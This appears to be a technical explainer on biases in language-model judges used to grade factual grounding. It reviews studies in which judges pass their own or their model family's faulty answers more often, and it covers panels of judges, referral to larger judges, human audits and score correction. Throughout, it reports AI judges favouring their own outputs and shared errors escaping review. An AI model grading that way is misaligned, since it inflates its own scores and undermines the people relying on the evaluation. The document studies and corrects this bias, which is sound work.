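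Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated one another's selections and their own. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify their source half the time. But after adjusting for quality and leniency, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings, the researchers found that judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale than those of other models.

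They take this as evidence against familiarity, at least in their setting. It could equally mean that familiar wording is what matters, because every selection came from the same list of sentences, none of which a model had written for the test.

### Why hiding the generator's name is not enough

Telling a judge who made a selection can change its rating. Chae and colleagues labelled some selections "your own selection" and others as the work of another language model. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's, whether or not the judge had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections 0.28 points higher when they were labelled as its own than when they had no label, while labelling them as another model's made little difference. A user should therefore remove model names from everything the judge reads, including file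 names and greetings such as "I'm Claude".

The judges in the four-family study weren't told which model had written each text, but they still favoured text from their own family. Both proposed causes of this bias can operate without names. Word choice can reveal the author, and a judge may favour text that it can easily predict.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the text as well. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, with a short explanation, and then judged their own unlabelled answers against a competitor's. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right, judges were more likely to prefer the wrong answer if they identified it as their own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference.

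Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the competitor's answer in the judge's own style. The judges preferred their own wrong answers more often than before, even though this change should have removed the bias. With no difference in style left, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

The same thing could happen with grounding. If a report says that a factory "ceased operations in its ninth year", two models from one family might both take this to mean that it operated for nine full years. The generator would then write the wrong closing date and the judge would pass it. Rewording the claim before grading would not help, because both models misread the source in the same way. Rewording is also risky, since changing a word can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

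### A test with two families

A small team can test whether a judge favours its own model family with two judges, two generators and one set of labelled claims. For example, the judges could be Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and the generators could be a larger Claude model and a larger GPT model.

1. Both generators answer the same questions from the same documents.
2. A model from a third family splits the answers into claims, because a Claude or GPT model might reword them all in its own style. The team removes any names and shuffles the claims.
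3. Two people label each claim without knowing which generator wrote it.
4. Both judges grade every claim with the same prompt.
5. The team works out each judge's false acceptance rate separately for each generator, and then does the same for false rejection.

The table gives made-up results for 100 unsupported claims from each generator.

| Judge | Accepts from Claude | Accepts from GPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
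| Haiku | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Luna | 24% | 22% | +2 points |

Family preference explains only part of Haiku's 10-point gap. Claude's errors may also be harder to spot, as Nemotron's plausible additions were, and Luna accepts 2 points more of them than of the other generator's errors. Subtracting Luna's gap from Haiku's leaves 8 points. A judge's overall leniency doesn't affect this result, because accepting 5 points more from both generators would leave its gap unchanged.

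Those 8 points are the sum of the two judges' family preferences. Haiku might favour Claude by 8 points, or each judge might favour its own family by 4. A third judge from neither family, such as Gemini Flash-Lite, can help separate the two preferences. The bias is probably Haiku's if the third judge's gap is also 2 points, and more likely Luna's if it is 10. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) divides a judge's two rates instead of subtracting them, which would give Haiku a ratio of 1.5.

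Comparing pass rates in the same way, without labels, can suggest a family preference that doesn't exist. Suppose both judges pass every supported claim, and Haiku accepts 30% of unsupported claims from either generator while Luna accepts 10%, so neither judge has a family preference. If 40% of Claude's claims and 10% of GPT's are unsupported, Haiku passes 72% of Claude's claims and 93% of GPT's, while Luna passes 64% and 91%. Haiku's pass rate is 8 points higher than Luna's for Claude and 2 points higher for GPT. The subtraction therefore gives 6 points in Claude's favour, only because Haiku is more lenient and Claude made more errors.

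The test is imprecise. If the two judges disagree on a fifth of the unsupported claims, the 8-point result has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 610 unsupported claims from each generator, or about 6,100 claims in total across both generators if a fifth of all claims are unsupported.

People don't have to label all 6,100 claims. A claim that both judges accept, or both reject, adds the same amount to each judge's rate and cancels in the subtraction. The judges can grade every claim for about $5, and if they disagree on 15%, people have roughly 900 disagreements to label. People also need to label a few hundred randomly chosen agreements, to estimate how many unsupported claims each generator wrote. The team should mix the two groups so that the labellers can't tell which claims divided the judges.

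## How much self-preference changes factual grades

Pombal and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and eleven other models for self-preference. Each model both wrote and judged answers. The judges marked each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, which is close to checking it claim by claim, whereas the judges in the four-family study chose between two answers. Haiku showed clear self-preference when judging computer code but none when judging medical advice, so a single figure for its bias would be misleading.

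### How often judges pass their own mistakes

The study used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the judge has to decide from the code whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench checks answers to medical questions against criteria written by people. Programs supplied the gold labels for the first two, so errors by human labellers can't explain those results.

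Let *O*(*j*, *g*) be the share of generator *g*'s failed items that judge *j* wrongly passes. This is the judge's false acceptance rate for that generator. The self-preference ratio is

*O*(*j*, *j*) / average of *O*(*j*, *g*) over generators outside the judge's family.

A ratio of 1 means the judge passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. The family ratio has the same denominator, but its numerator is the average rate at which the judge passes failures from the other models in its family.

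For example, Haiku's answers broke 96 IFEval instructions, and Haiku as a judge passed 44 of those failures, or 45.8%. It passed an average of 39.8% of the failures of the ten models from other developers. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1.15. The table shows the results for the Claude models and GPT-5, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge and task | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Self ratio | Family ratio |
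|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, instructions | 45.8% | 39.8% | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Haiku 4.5, code | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 1.70 (1.58–1.82) |
| Haiku 4.5, health | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) |
| Sonnet 4.5, instructions | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.10 (0.90–1.37) |
| Sonnet 4.5, code | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 1.62 (1.48–1.77) |
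| Sonnet 4.5, health | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) | 0.89 (0.84–0.95) |
| GPT-5, instructions | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 1.16 (0.63–1.75) |
| GPT-5, code | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 11.91 (9.89–14.29) |
| GPT-5, health | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) | 1.37 (1.31–1.44) |

Haiku and Sonnet were the only Claude models in the study, so Haiku's family ratio measures how it graded Sonnet. This ratio is the most useful figure for anyone who wants Haiku to grade a larger Claude model. On code, Haiku was as lenient with Sonnet's failures as with its own, but it showed no clear preference for Sonnet on instructions or health.

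The intervals for code are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated them as if every test were independent, but the 5,685 tests cover only 177 problems. A judge that misreads one program will probably misjudge several of its tests.

### Why GPT-5's ratio reached 20

GPT-5 and Haiku each passed 38% of their own failed tests, but GPT-5's ratio is 20 and Haiku's is 1.7, because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of other models' failed tests. When a judge makes so few errors on other models' code, a small change in that error rate can change the ratio a lot. If GPT-5 had passed 3.9%, its ratio would have halved to about 10, while the gap between its two rates would have shrunk only from 36 percentage points to 34.

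The ratio also compares different sets of mistakes. GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, so its few failures were mostly on problems it had misunderstood or unusual inputs it had overlooked. A judge prone to the same errors would miss them again. Weaker models also failed on problems that GPT-5 could easily solve.

To account for differences in grading difficulty, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. In the three harder groups they report for GPT-5, its ratio was between 7 and 15, and in the easiest it passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong generator at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against the largest Qwen model. The difficulty of GPT-5's failures therefore explains only part of its ratio.

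Haiku's code ratio also varied with difficulty. It was 1.05, 1.56, 2.78 and 1.20 in four groups ordered from hardest to easiest, and only the middle two values are clearly above 1.

These controls can't separate favouritism from a shared misunderstanding. Two models can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may detect the cause of Sonnet's failure more easily than the cause of its own. Both favouritism and a shared misunderstanding raise the model's leaderboard score.

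### Reasoning, recognition and length

More reasoning did not reduce the bias. At its default setting, Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the IFEval instructions correctly and had a self ratio of 0.98. With reasoning effort set to low, medium or high, its accuracy rose to about 92%, but its self ratio rose to 1.55–1.63 and its family ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.40–1.53. Some of the increase may again come from a smaller denominator, since a more accurate judge passes fewer failures from unrelated models. The researchers didn't repeat the test with Haiku, but the result is a reason for caution with Haiku 5.5, because users can't switch off its reasoning.

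Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open models whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own output and 0.72 when it did not. On instructions, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. Predictable wording did not explain the bias on code, where the ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs the judges found most predictable.

Output length made a larger difference. Across all twelve judges, the code ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a model's outputs to 5.32 for the longest. The health ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. Long programs are harder to check, so a judge is more likely to repeat its own mistake. Long answers could have the same effect on a grounding judge, which is another reason to grade one claim at a time.

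Among the open models, self-preference on IFEval was much stronger when the judge chose between two outputs than when it marked requirements or gave an overall score. Studies of head-to-head choices may therefore overstate the bias of a judge that passes or fails single claims.

### Effects on health scores

No program can check the HealthBench criteria, so the study used the majority vote of five models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, as its reference. Sonnet therefore helped decide which of its own verdicts counted as errors, which could hide self-preference. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, Sonnet's self ratio hardly changed (0.93 to 0.94) and Haiku's stayed at 0.90. GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so the original vote did hide self-preference in some judges.

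The study also measured the effect on final scores out of 100. For each judge and generator, it subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all generators to remove general leniency. Each row below is one judge.

| Judge | Haiku 4.5's answers | Sonnet 4.5's answers | GPT-5's answers | Gemma 3 4B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
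| Sonnet 4.5 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +4.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5.0 | −6.9 | −12.5 | +10.9 |

Haiku gave both its own answers and GPT-5's 1.0 extra point. The ten judges from other families also gave Haiku's answers a median of 1.0 extra point, so Haiku did not favour itself by the column-wise comparison. It gave Sonnet 0.5 extra points, compared with a median of −0.1 from judges in other families, so any preference for the larger model in its family was small.

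GPT-5's 4.6 points are harder to explain away. Both Claude judges also rated GPT-5 above the reference, but by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

Part of Gemma's 10.9 points comes from poor judging, which raises the scores of weak generators, such as the smallest Qwen model, and lowers those of strong ones. This fits with Gemma underscoring GPT-5, the best generator, by 12.5 points. But poor judging alone should have helped the two Llama models at least as much, since their reference scores were lower than Gemma 3 4B's, and Gemma gave them at most 1.6 extra points. It gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 8.5 extra points, so its preference for its own family looks real.

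A judge can have a ratio below 1 and still raise its own score, as Haiku did. The ratio counts only failures that the judge wrongly passed. The score also depends on how often the judge wrongly failed a good answer and how many points each criterion was worth.

Pombal and colleagues found no clear difference in self-preference among criteria that tested accuracy, completeness or communication quality. They found more self-preference on questions about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimate for communication was very imprecise.

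### From error rates to points

Suppose a grounding judge accepts 40% of unsupported claims from its own family and 30% from other models. If 20% of each generator's claims are unsupported, the family's pass rate gets an unearned 2 points, because the extra 10% applies to only a fifth of the claims. In general,

extra points = *u* × (*A*₁ − *A*₀) + (1 − *u*) × (*R*₀ − *R*₁),

where *u* is the percentage of claims that are unsupported divided by 100, *A* is the false acceptance rate and *R* the false rejection rate, both in percent. The subscript 1 stands for the judge's family and 0 for other generators.

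The ratio in this example is 1.33. With rates of 4% and 3%, the ratio would be the same, but the advantage would be only 0.2 points.

The code results show that a ratio can be a poor predictor of the effect on a score. GPT-5 failed about 6% of the tests and passed its own failures 36 percentage points more often than those of unrelated models, which would add about 2.1 points to its score. Haiku failed about 18% of the tests and had a gap of 16 points, which would add about 2.9. Haiku's ratio is less than a tenth of GPT-5's, but its bias would raise its score more because it failed more tests.

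The second half of the formula matters when most claims are supported. If the judge in the example also rejects 8% of supported claims from its own family and 10% of those from other models, the family gains another 1.6 points, which the ratio does not reflect.

### FACTS Grounding scores by judge

The evidence on grounding itself is older and comes from the FACTS Grounding benchmark, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged long answers from nine models, including the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues report that the judges rated their own outputs an average of 3.23 percentage points higher than those of other models.

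The published scores allow a closer look at each judge, covering a public ("open") set of 860 questions and a private ("blind") set of 859. Here is the calculation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on the open set.

| Judge | Score for Haiku's answers | Judge's average for all nine models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 78.2 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.8 | 83.6 | +2.2 |
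| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 67.9 | −0.7 |

Subtracting each judge's average score removes most of the effect of its general leniency. After this adjustment, the Gemini and GPT judges scored Haiku an average of 0.75 points above the typical model, while the Claude judge scored it 3.8 points above, a difference of about 3.0 points. The next table shows the same calculation for each judge's own answers and those of a smaller model from the same family.

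| Judge | Generator | Open set | Blind set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | itself | +4.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4o | itself | +1.7 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | itself | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −2.5 | −3.7 |

Jacovi and colleagues don't report these differences, and the models are long out of date. Most of the scores used to calculate the differences have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so a single 3-point difference is weak evidence. The Claude judge's preference for Haiku is a bit more convincing because it appears on two separate sets of questions.

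The drop from +4.7 to +0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be a mistake in the published scores. A second table gives the final scores, after the benchmark disqualified answers that didn't address the request. The benchmark disqualifies the same answers under every judge, so the judges' scores should fall by similar amounts. But on the blind set, Sonnet's score fell by about 6 points under the Gemini and GPT judges and by 1 point under its own. In the final scores, the Claude judge favours itself by 4.4 and 4.5 points on the two sets, and favours Haiku by 2.7 and 2.6.

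The calculation also assumes that the judges' scores have the same spread, which they don't. On the open set, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 50 to 82 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 69 to 91. A judge with a narrower range will seem to underrate the best models, which probably explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to underrate Gemini 1.5 Flash, the top model by these scores. The effect is smaller for Haiku because its scores were nearer the average.

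Some of the Claude judge's apparent preference could also come from its prompt, the only one of the three that didn't ask for quotations. These answers have no human labels, so the Claude judge could even be the one that graded Haiku correctly.

Even so, 3 points would have mattered on this leaderboard. Averaged over all the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82.7 before disqualification, only 0.5 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 82.2. The comparison also shows a large Claude model grading a small one, which is less useful to someone choosing a cheap judge than the reverse would be.

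### Evidence against a general family preference

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) detected no self-preference in a Claude judge. Its benchmark asks models about things that images and videos imply but don't show, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against a reference answer and a short list of requirements. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash then regraded the answers of five models.

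Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of answers, with kappas of at least 0.92. Opus 5's grading lowered its own score by 0.44 points, or about two answers on a benchmark of 522 questions. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that it does not favour itself. A small preference could still exist, and the result covers only one Claude judge grading itself.

The task may explain the result, since Opus 5 was given the correct answer and didn't have to solve the problem again. In the code test, the judge had to work out whether the program was right, and could repeat the mistake it had made when writing it. A grounding judge does some of both, because it can check some claims directly against the source but has to infer whether others are supported. If this explanation is right, family preference should be stronger on claims that need inference. Nobody appears to have tested that, and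 Sonnet's higher ratio with reasoning on simple instructions is some evidence against dividing tasks this neatly.

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026), twelve judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages. Judges from the same family agreed with one another about as much as judges from different families did, with average kappas of 0.30 and 0.29. This doesn't add to the evidence against family preference, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini could disagree about many pairs and still both be too generous to GPT models.

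Mikhailov and colleagues measured favouritism directly and found it in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related generator. For each pairing, they calculated how much more often the judge preferred the generator's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The human preference largely cancels because it appears in both figures, so this method is close to the column-wise comparison.

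Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and Claude 3 Opus by 6.3. On truthfulness alone, the figures were 7.6 and 6.9. Other model families were less consistent. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but rated GPT-4's answers 7.0 points lower than the unrelated judges did, and Llama 3.3 70B graded its own answers slightly harshly.

These numbers are larger than those from FACTS Grounding, but they aren't error rates for a grounding judge, because the judges had no source to check and were choosing between two answers, the format in which self-preference was strongest on IFEval. People called 72% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness, while the judges called far fewer ties. A judge that picks a winner between two equally truthful answers must do so on some other basis, possibly familiar style.

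### Claude and GPT judges with opposite winners

Judges can also disagree sharply about a generator for reasons that have little to do with model family. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) used the same three judges to grade answers from GPT-4o and their company's 3.8-billion-parameter model to 500 questions from FACTS Grounding.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Humains-Junior | GPT-4o's lead |
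|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 75.2% | +12.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 77.6% | −8.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 65.4% | −1.6 points |
| Average | 73.5% | 72.7% | +0.8 points |

Neither generator was a Claude model. The Claude judge strongly preferred GPT-4o's answers, and the GPT-4o judge preferred the other model's answers to its own. With 500 questions, neither preference is likely to be chance, and a simple bias toward a judge's own model family can't explain either one.

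One possible cause is the format of the answers. GPT-4o received an ordinary prompt, while Humains-Junior was told to analyse the question and the document before responding. In one example, its analysis included the caveat that a product review didn't name any cot as the best. Some judges may reward such caution, while others may reject claims in the extra text. Training may also have contributed. The company trained Humains-Junior on larger models' conversations, and if those were GPT models, its style may have been similar to the GPT-4o judge's. Yaron and colleagues don't name the models.

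The conclusion that GPT-4o and the company's small model are equivalent to within 5 points depends on the two judges' preferences cancelling out. Without the GPT-4o judge, GPT-4o would lead by 5.5 points. Without the Claude judge, it would trail by 5.1. The company also had an interest in finding its model level with GPT-4o.

The Claude and GPT judges' estimates of the gap between these two models differed by 21 points, several times the family preference in the earlier FACTS scores. A disagreement between Haiku and Luna over how to rank two generators therefore does not by itself show that either judge favors models from its own family.

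## Panels, referral to a larger judge, and correction of scores

Small judges are cheap enough that users can afford to add safeguards. Several can vote on each claim, though this is usually only slightly more accurate than using the best single judge. Users can also refer doubtful claims to a larger judge or a person. This can save most of the cost of using a large judge for every claim, but it misses errors that the small judge makes confidently. Human labels can correct the average score, but they do not change individual verdicts.

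### Panels of small judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different developers. Their panel of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R decided by majority vote whether an answer matched a reference answer. The judges had no source to check answers against, so this did not test grounding. The table shows kappa with human graders on three sets of questions.

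| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the price, and it reduced but did not eliminate the effect of each judge's preference for its own model family. But Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three sets, and the panel beat Haiku by at most 0.014 in kappa. GPT-4 did badly partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

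Later tests compare panels with their best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of several benchmarks. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging grounding. The gold label is the majority view of 100 people. Laddha and colleagues tested every possible three-judge panel from their five best small judges, ten in all, on marking solutions against a reference answer.

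| Task | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, nine judges | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI, nine judges | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation), nine judges | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer), nine judges | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Marking solutions, best panel of three small judges | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The comparison slightly favours the best single judge, because identifying that judge requires labels. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with no labels, while someone who has labelled 500 claims can find the best judge and use it alone.

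Having small judges debate their verdicts did not help either. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, accuracy after debate was 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than that of the strongest judge taking part.

### Why shared errors limit the gain

If three judges each get 10% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same claim is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. A majority vote would therefore make almost three quarters fewer errors than a single judge.

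If half of each judge's errors come from the same 5% of claims that all three get wrong, a vote can't correct those errors. On the other 95% of claims, each judge errs 5.3% of the time, and the majority is wrong on about 0.8% of them. The panel's error rate is then 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%. A single judge with an error rate of 6% would do nearly as well with a third of the calls.

Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

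effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got almost the same result with 32 judges, which were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by this measure.

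Choosing judges from different developers seems to make their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46, presumably because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

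A user with labels can instead choose judges whose errors differ. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Most of the gain came from dropping strong models that duplicated one another, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. They chose the swaps using the same items on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new items is likely to be smaller.

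Repeated votes from one model help even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Arguments for panels often rest on disagreement between the judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check single assertions, and reports pairwise kappas between 0.58 and 0.77 as evidence that no judge is redundant. The kappas do show that the judges differ, but a strict judge and a lenient one will often disagree even if both are poor. Only human labels can show whether the majority is right more often than the best of the three.

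### Giving better judges more weight

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used labels to weight a panel. Their benchmark grades child safety, not grounding, and its judges are the same three large models. Each judge rates a response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the panel calls the response unacceptable if the weighted score is at least 1.7:

score = 0.70 × Opus + 0.25 × GPT + 0.05 × Gemini

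The researchers chose the weights and cut-off that best matched human labels. The weighted panel reached a kappa of 0.55 with those labels, compared with 0.50 for equal weights. Two parents who rated the same responses agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.52.

These weights make Opus almost the only judge. If Opus gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the score is exactly 1.7, so a 2 from Opus is enough to reject any response. A 5 from Gemini, with a 1 from each of the others, gives only 1.2. The published comparison doesn't include Opus alone, so it doesn't show whether the other two judges add anything. Some of the gain may also come from overfitting. According to the appendix, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights on the same labels they used to compute the 0.55, although they call those labels held out in the main text.

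### Referring doubtful claims

Referral requires a sign that a verdict may be wrong, such as disagreement between cheap judges. On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their verdict was right on 90.9% of these. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681. Referring every item on which the judges disagreed would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have meant referring two thirds of all items. Two judges would disagree less often than nine, and people had also disagreed to a medium or high degree on two thirds of the sampled items.

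The other common sign is low confidence. When Li and colleagues tested the decision model Jev, they used the probability Jev gave its own verdict as its confidence. If this was below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. One of the benchmarks, HaluEval, tests grounding by having the judge check answers against supplied evidence. It has 1,500 questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer.

| Benchmark | Items referred | GPT-6's accuracy | Accuracy with referral | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
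|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (grounding) | 17% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 20% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 25% | 92.5% | 93.8% | 26% |
| JudgeBench (the same, on hard problems) | 65% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 66% |

On HaluEval, referral gained less than a point over Jev alone, which scored 87.3%. Wrong labels hide part of the benefit. In a sample of 240 answers, a person rechecked the labels that either judge had contradicted. With the corrected labels, Jev scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%, and referring 11% of the answers was enough to match GPT-6. These results are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the referral thresholds using the same items they scored.

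They also ran a live test with thresholds fixed in advance, on 570 pairs of answers to difficult questions. Referral matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% exactly, but 74% of the pairs went to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

A threshold from one task can therefore be badly wrong for another. To set one, a user runs both judges on about 100 labelled items and calculates how much accuracy each threshold would lose compared with using the large judge throughout. The user can then choose the threshold that refers the fewest items while keeping even the pessimistic end of a confidence interval for that loss within a limit of, say, two points. Li and colleagues found that, with so few labels, this rule has about a 5% chance of losing more than two points in use, compared with about 45% if only the estimated loss has to stay within the limit.

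Referral is worthwhile only if the small judge is often both confident and right. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the small judge agreed with the large one on just 34% to 66% of items, depending on the benchmark. To reach the required accuracy, it had to refer 92% to 100% of items, including every item on HaluEval.

Ordinary language models may also be worse than decision models at signalling doubt. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini give a probability with each verdict and chose its threshold by the same rule as Jev's. GPT-4.1 mini could settle 48% of the RewardBench pairs and 8% of the JudgeBench pairs, while Jev could settle 75% and 35%. They didn't test Haiku, but for someone using it, disagreement with a second cheap judge such as Luna may be a more practical sign of doubt.

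Some methods let the user choose a target level of agreement with people instead of with a larger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduced this approach for language-model judges, with a statistical guarantee that accepted verdicts reach the chosen level. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to judgments of summaries, passing unsettled items from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion-parameter one and then to GPT-OSS-120B. With a target of 70% agreement, the three models settled 93.0% of the items, and the smallest settled more than half. The remaining 7% would need a person. But 70% is a low target, and at higher targets the models settled fewer items, with the larger models handling a greater share.

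### Shared errors and random audits

Suppose Haiku and Luna each wrongly accept 200 of 1,000 unsupported claims, and 120 of these are the same claims. The 160 claims on which they disagree go to a larger judge. Even if that judge is perfect, the system's false acceptance rate is still 12%, because the 120 shared errors never reach it.

Referring verdicts to a larger judge when confidence is low can miss errors in the same way. On HaluEval, Jev's confidence was at least 90% in 171 of the roughly 380 verdicts that the benchmark's labels mark as wrong. Many of those labels are mistaken, but any real errors among the 171 would have gone uncorrected.

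Referring more claims might not have fixed these errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other language models repeated Jev's wrong answers most often when Jev was most confident, in 81% to 93% of cases depending on the benchmark. This is why referral rarely beats a good single judge. Starting with Jev and using inexpensive models as the second judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, but it cut the cost by more than half on most of the benchmarks.

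Only an audit of the claims that were not referred to the larger judge can reveal these errors. A person takes a random sample of the claims the cheap judges agreed on and labels them without seeing the verdicts. If the judges' verdicts are wrong on 12 of 400 claims, the error rate is 3%, with a margin of about 1.7 points. In a run with 85,000 agreed claims, that would mean about 1,100 to 4,000 wrong verdicts. If the main worry is unsupported claims reaching readers, the auditor should sample mostly from the claims that both judges passed.

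The auditor has to be a person because a larger model is likely to make the same errors. The claims to audit also have to be chosen at random. An auditor who picks suspicious claims will find more errors, but can't use them to estimate how many remain.

### Correcting a pass rate

A user who wants only an overall score doesn't have to fix individual verdicts. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's reported pass rate, where *x* is the share of claims that are supported, gives

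observed rate = false acceptance + *x* × (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

and solving for *x* gives the true pass rate:

*x* = (observed rate − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

In the 500-claim example, judge A passed 84% of the claims and judge B passed 72%. The formula gives

- Judge A: (0.84 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%
- Judge B: (0.72 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.125 − 0.10) = 0.62 / 0.775 = 80%

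Both answers had to be 80%, because the error rates came from those same claims. The formula becomes useful on new claims. If the generator gets worse and only 70% of its claims are supported, A will pass 78.5% and B 64.25%, and the formula will correct both figures to 70%.

The corrected score is less certain for the weaker judge, because the formula divides by a smaller number. The 500-claim test puts A's false acceptance rate anywhere between about 30% and 50%. At 30%, an observed rate of 84% corrects to 83%, and at 50% it corrects to 76%. B's false acceptance rate lies between about 4% and 16%, which moves its corrected score only between 81% and 78%. If the new run is large, the margin of error that allows for both error rates is roughly

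1.96 × √((1 − *x*)² × *v*ₐ + *x*² × *v*ᵣ) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

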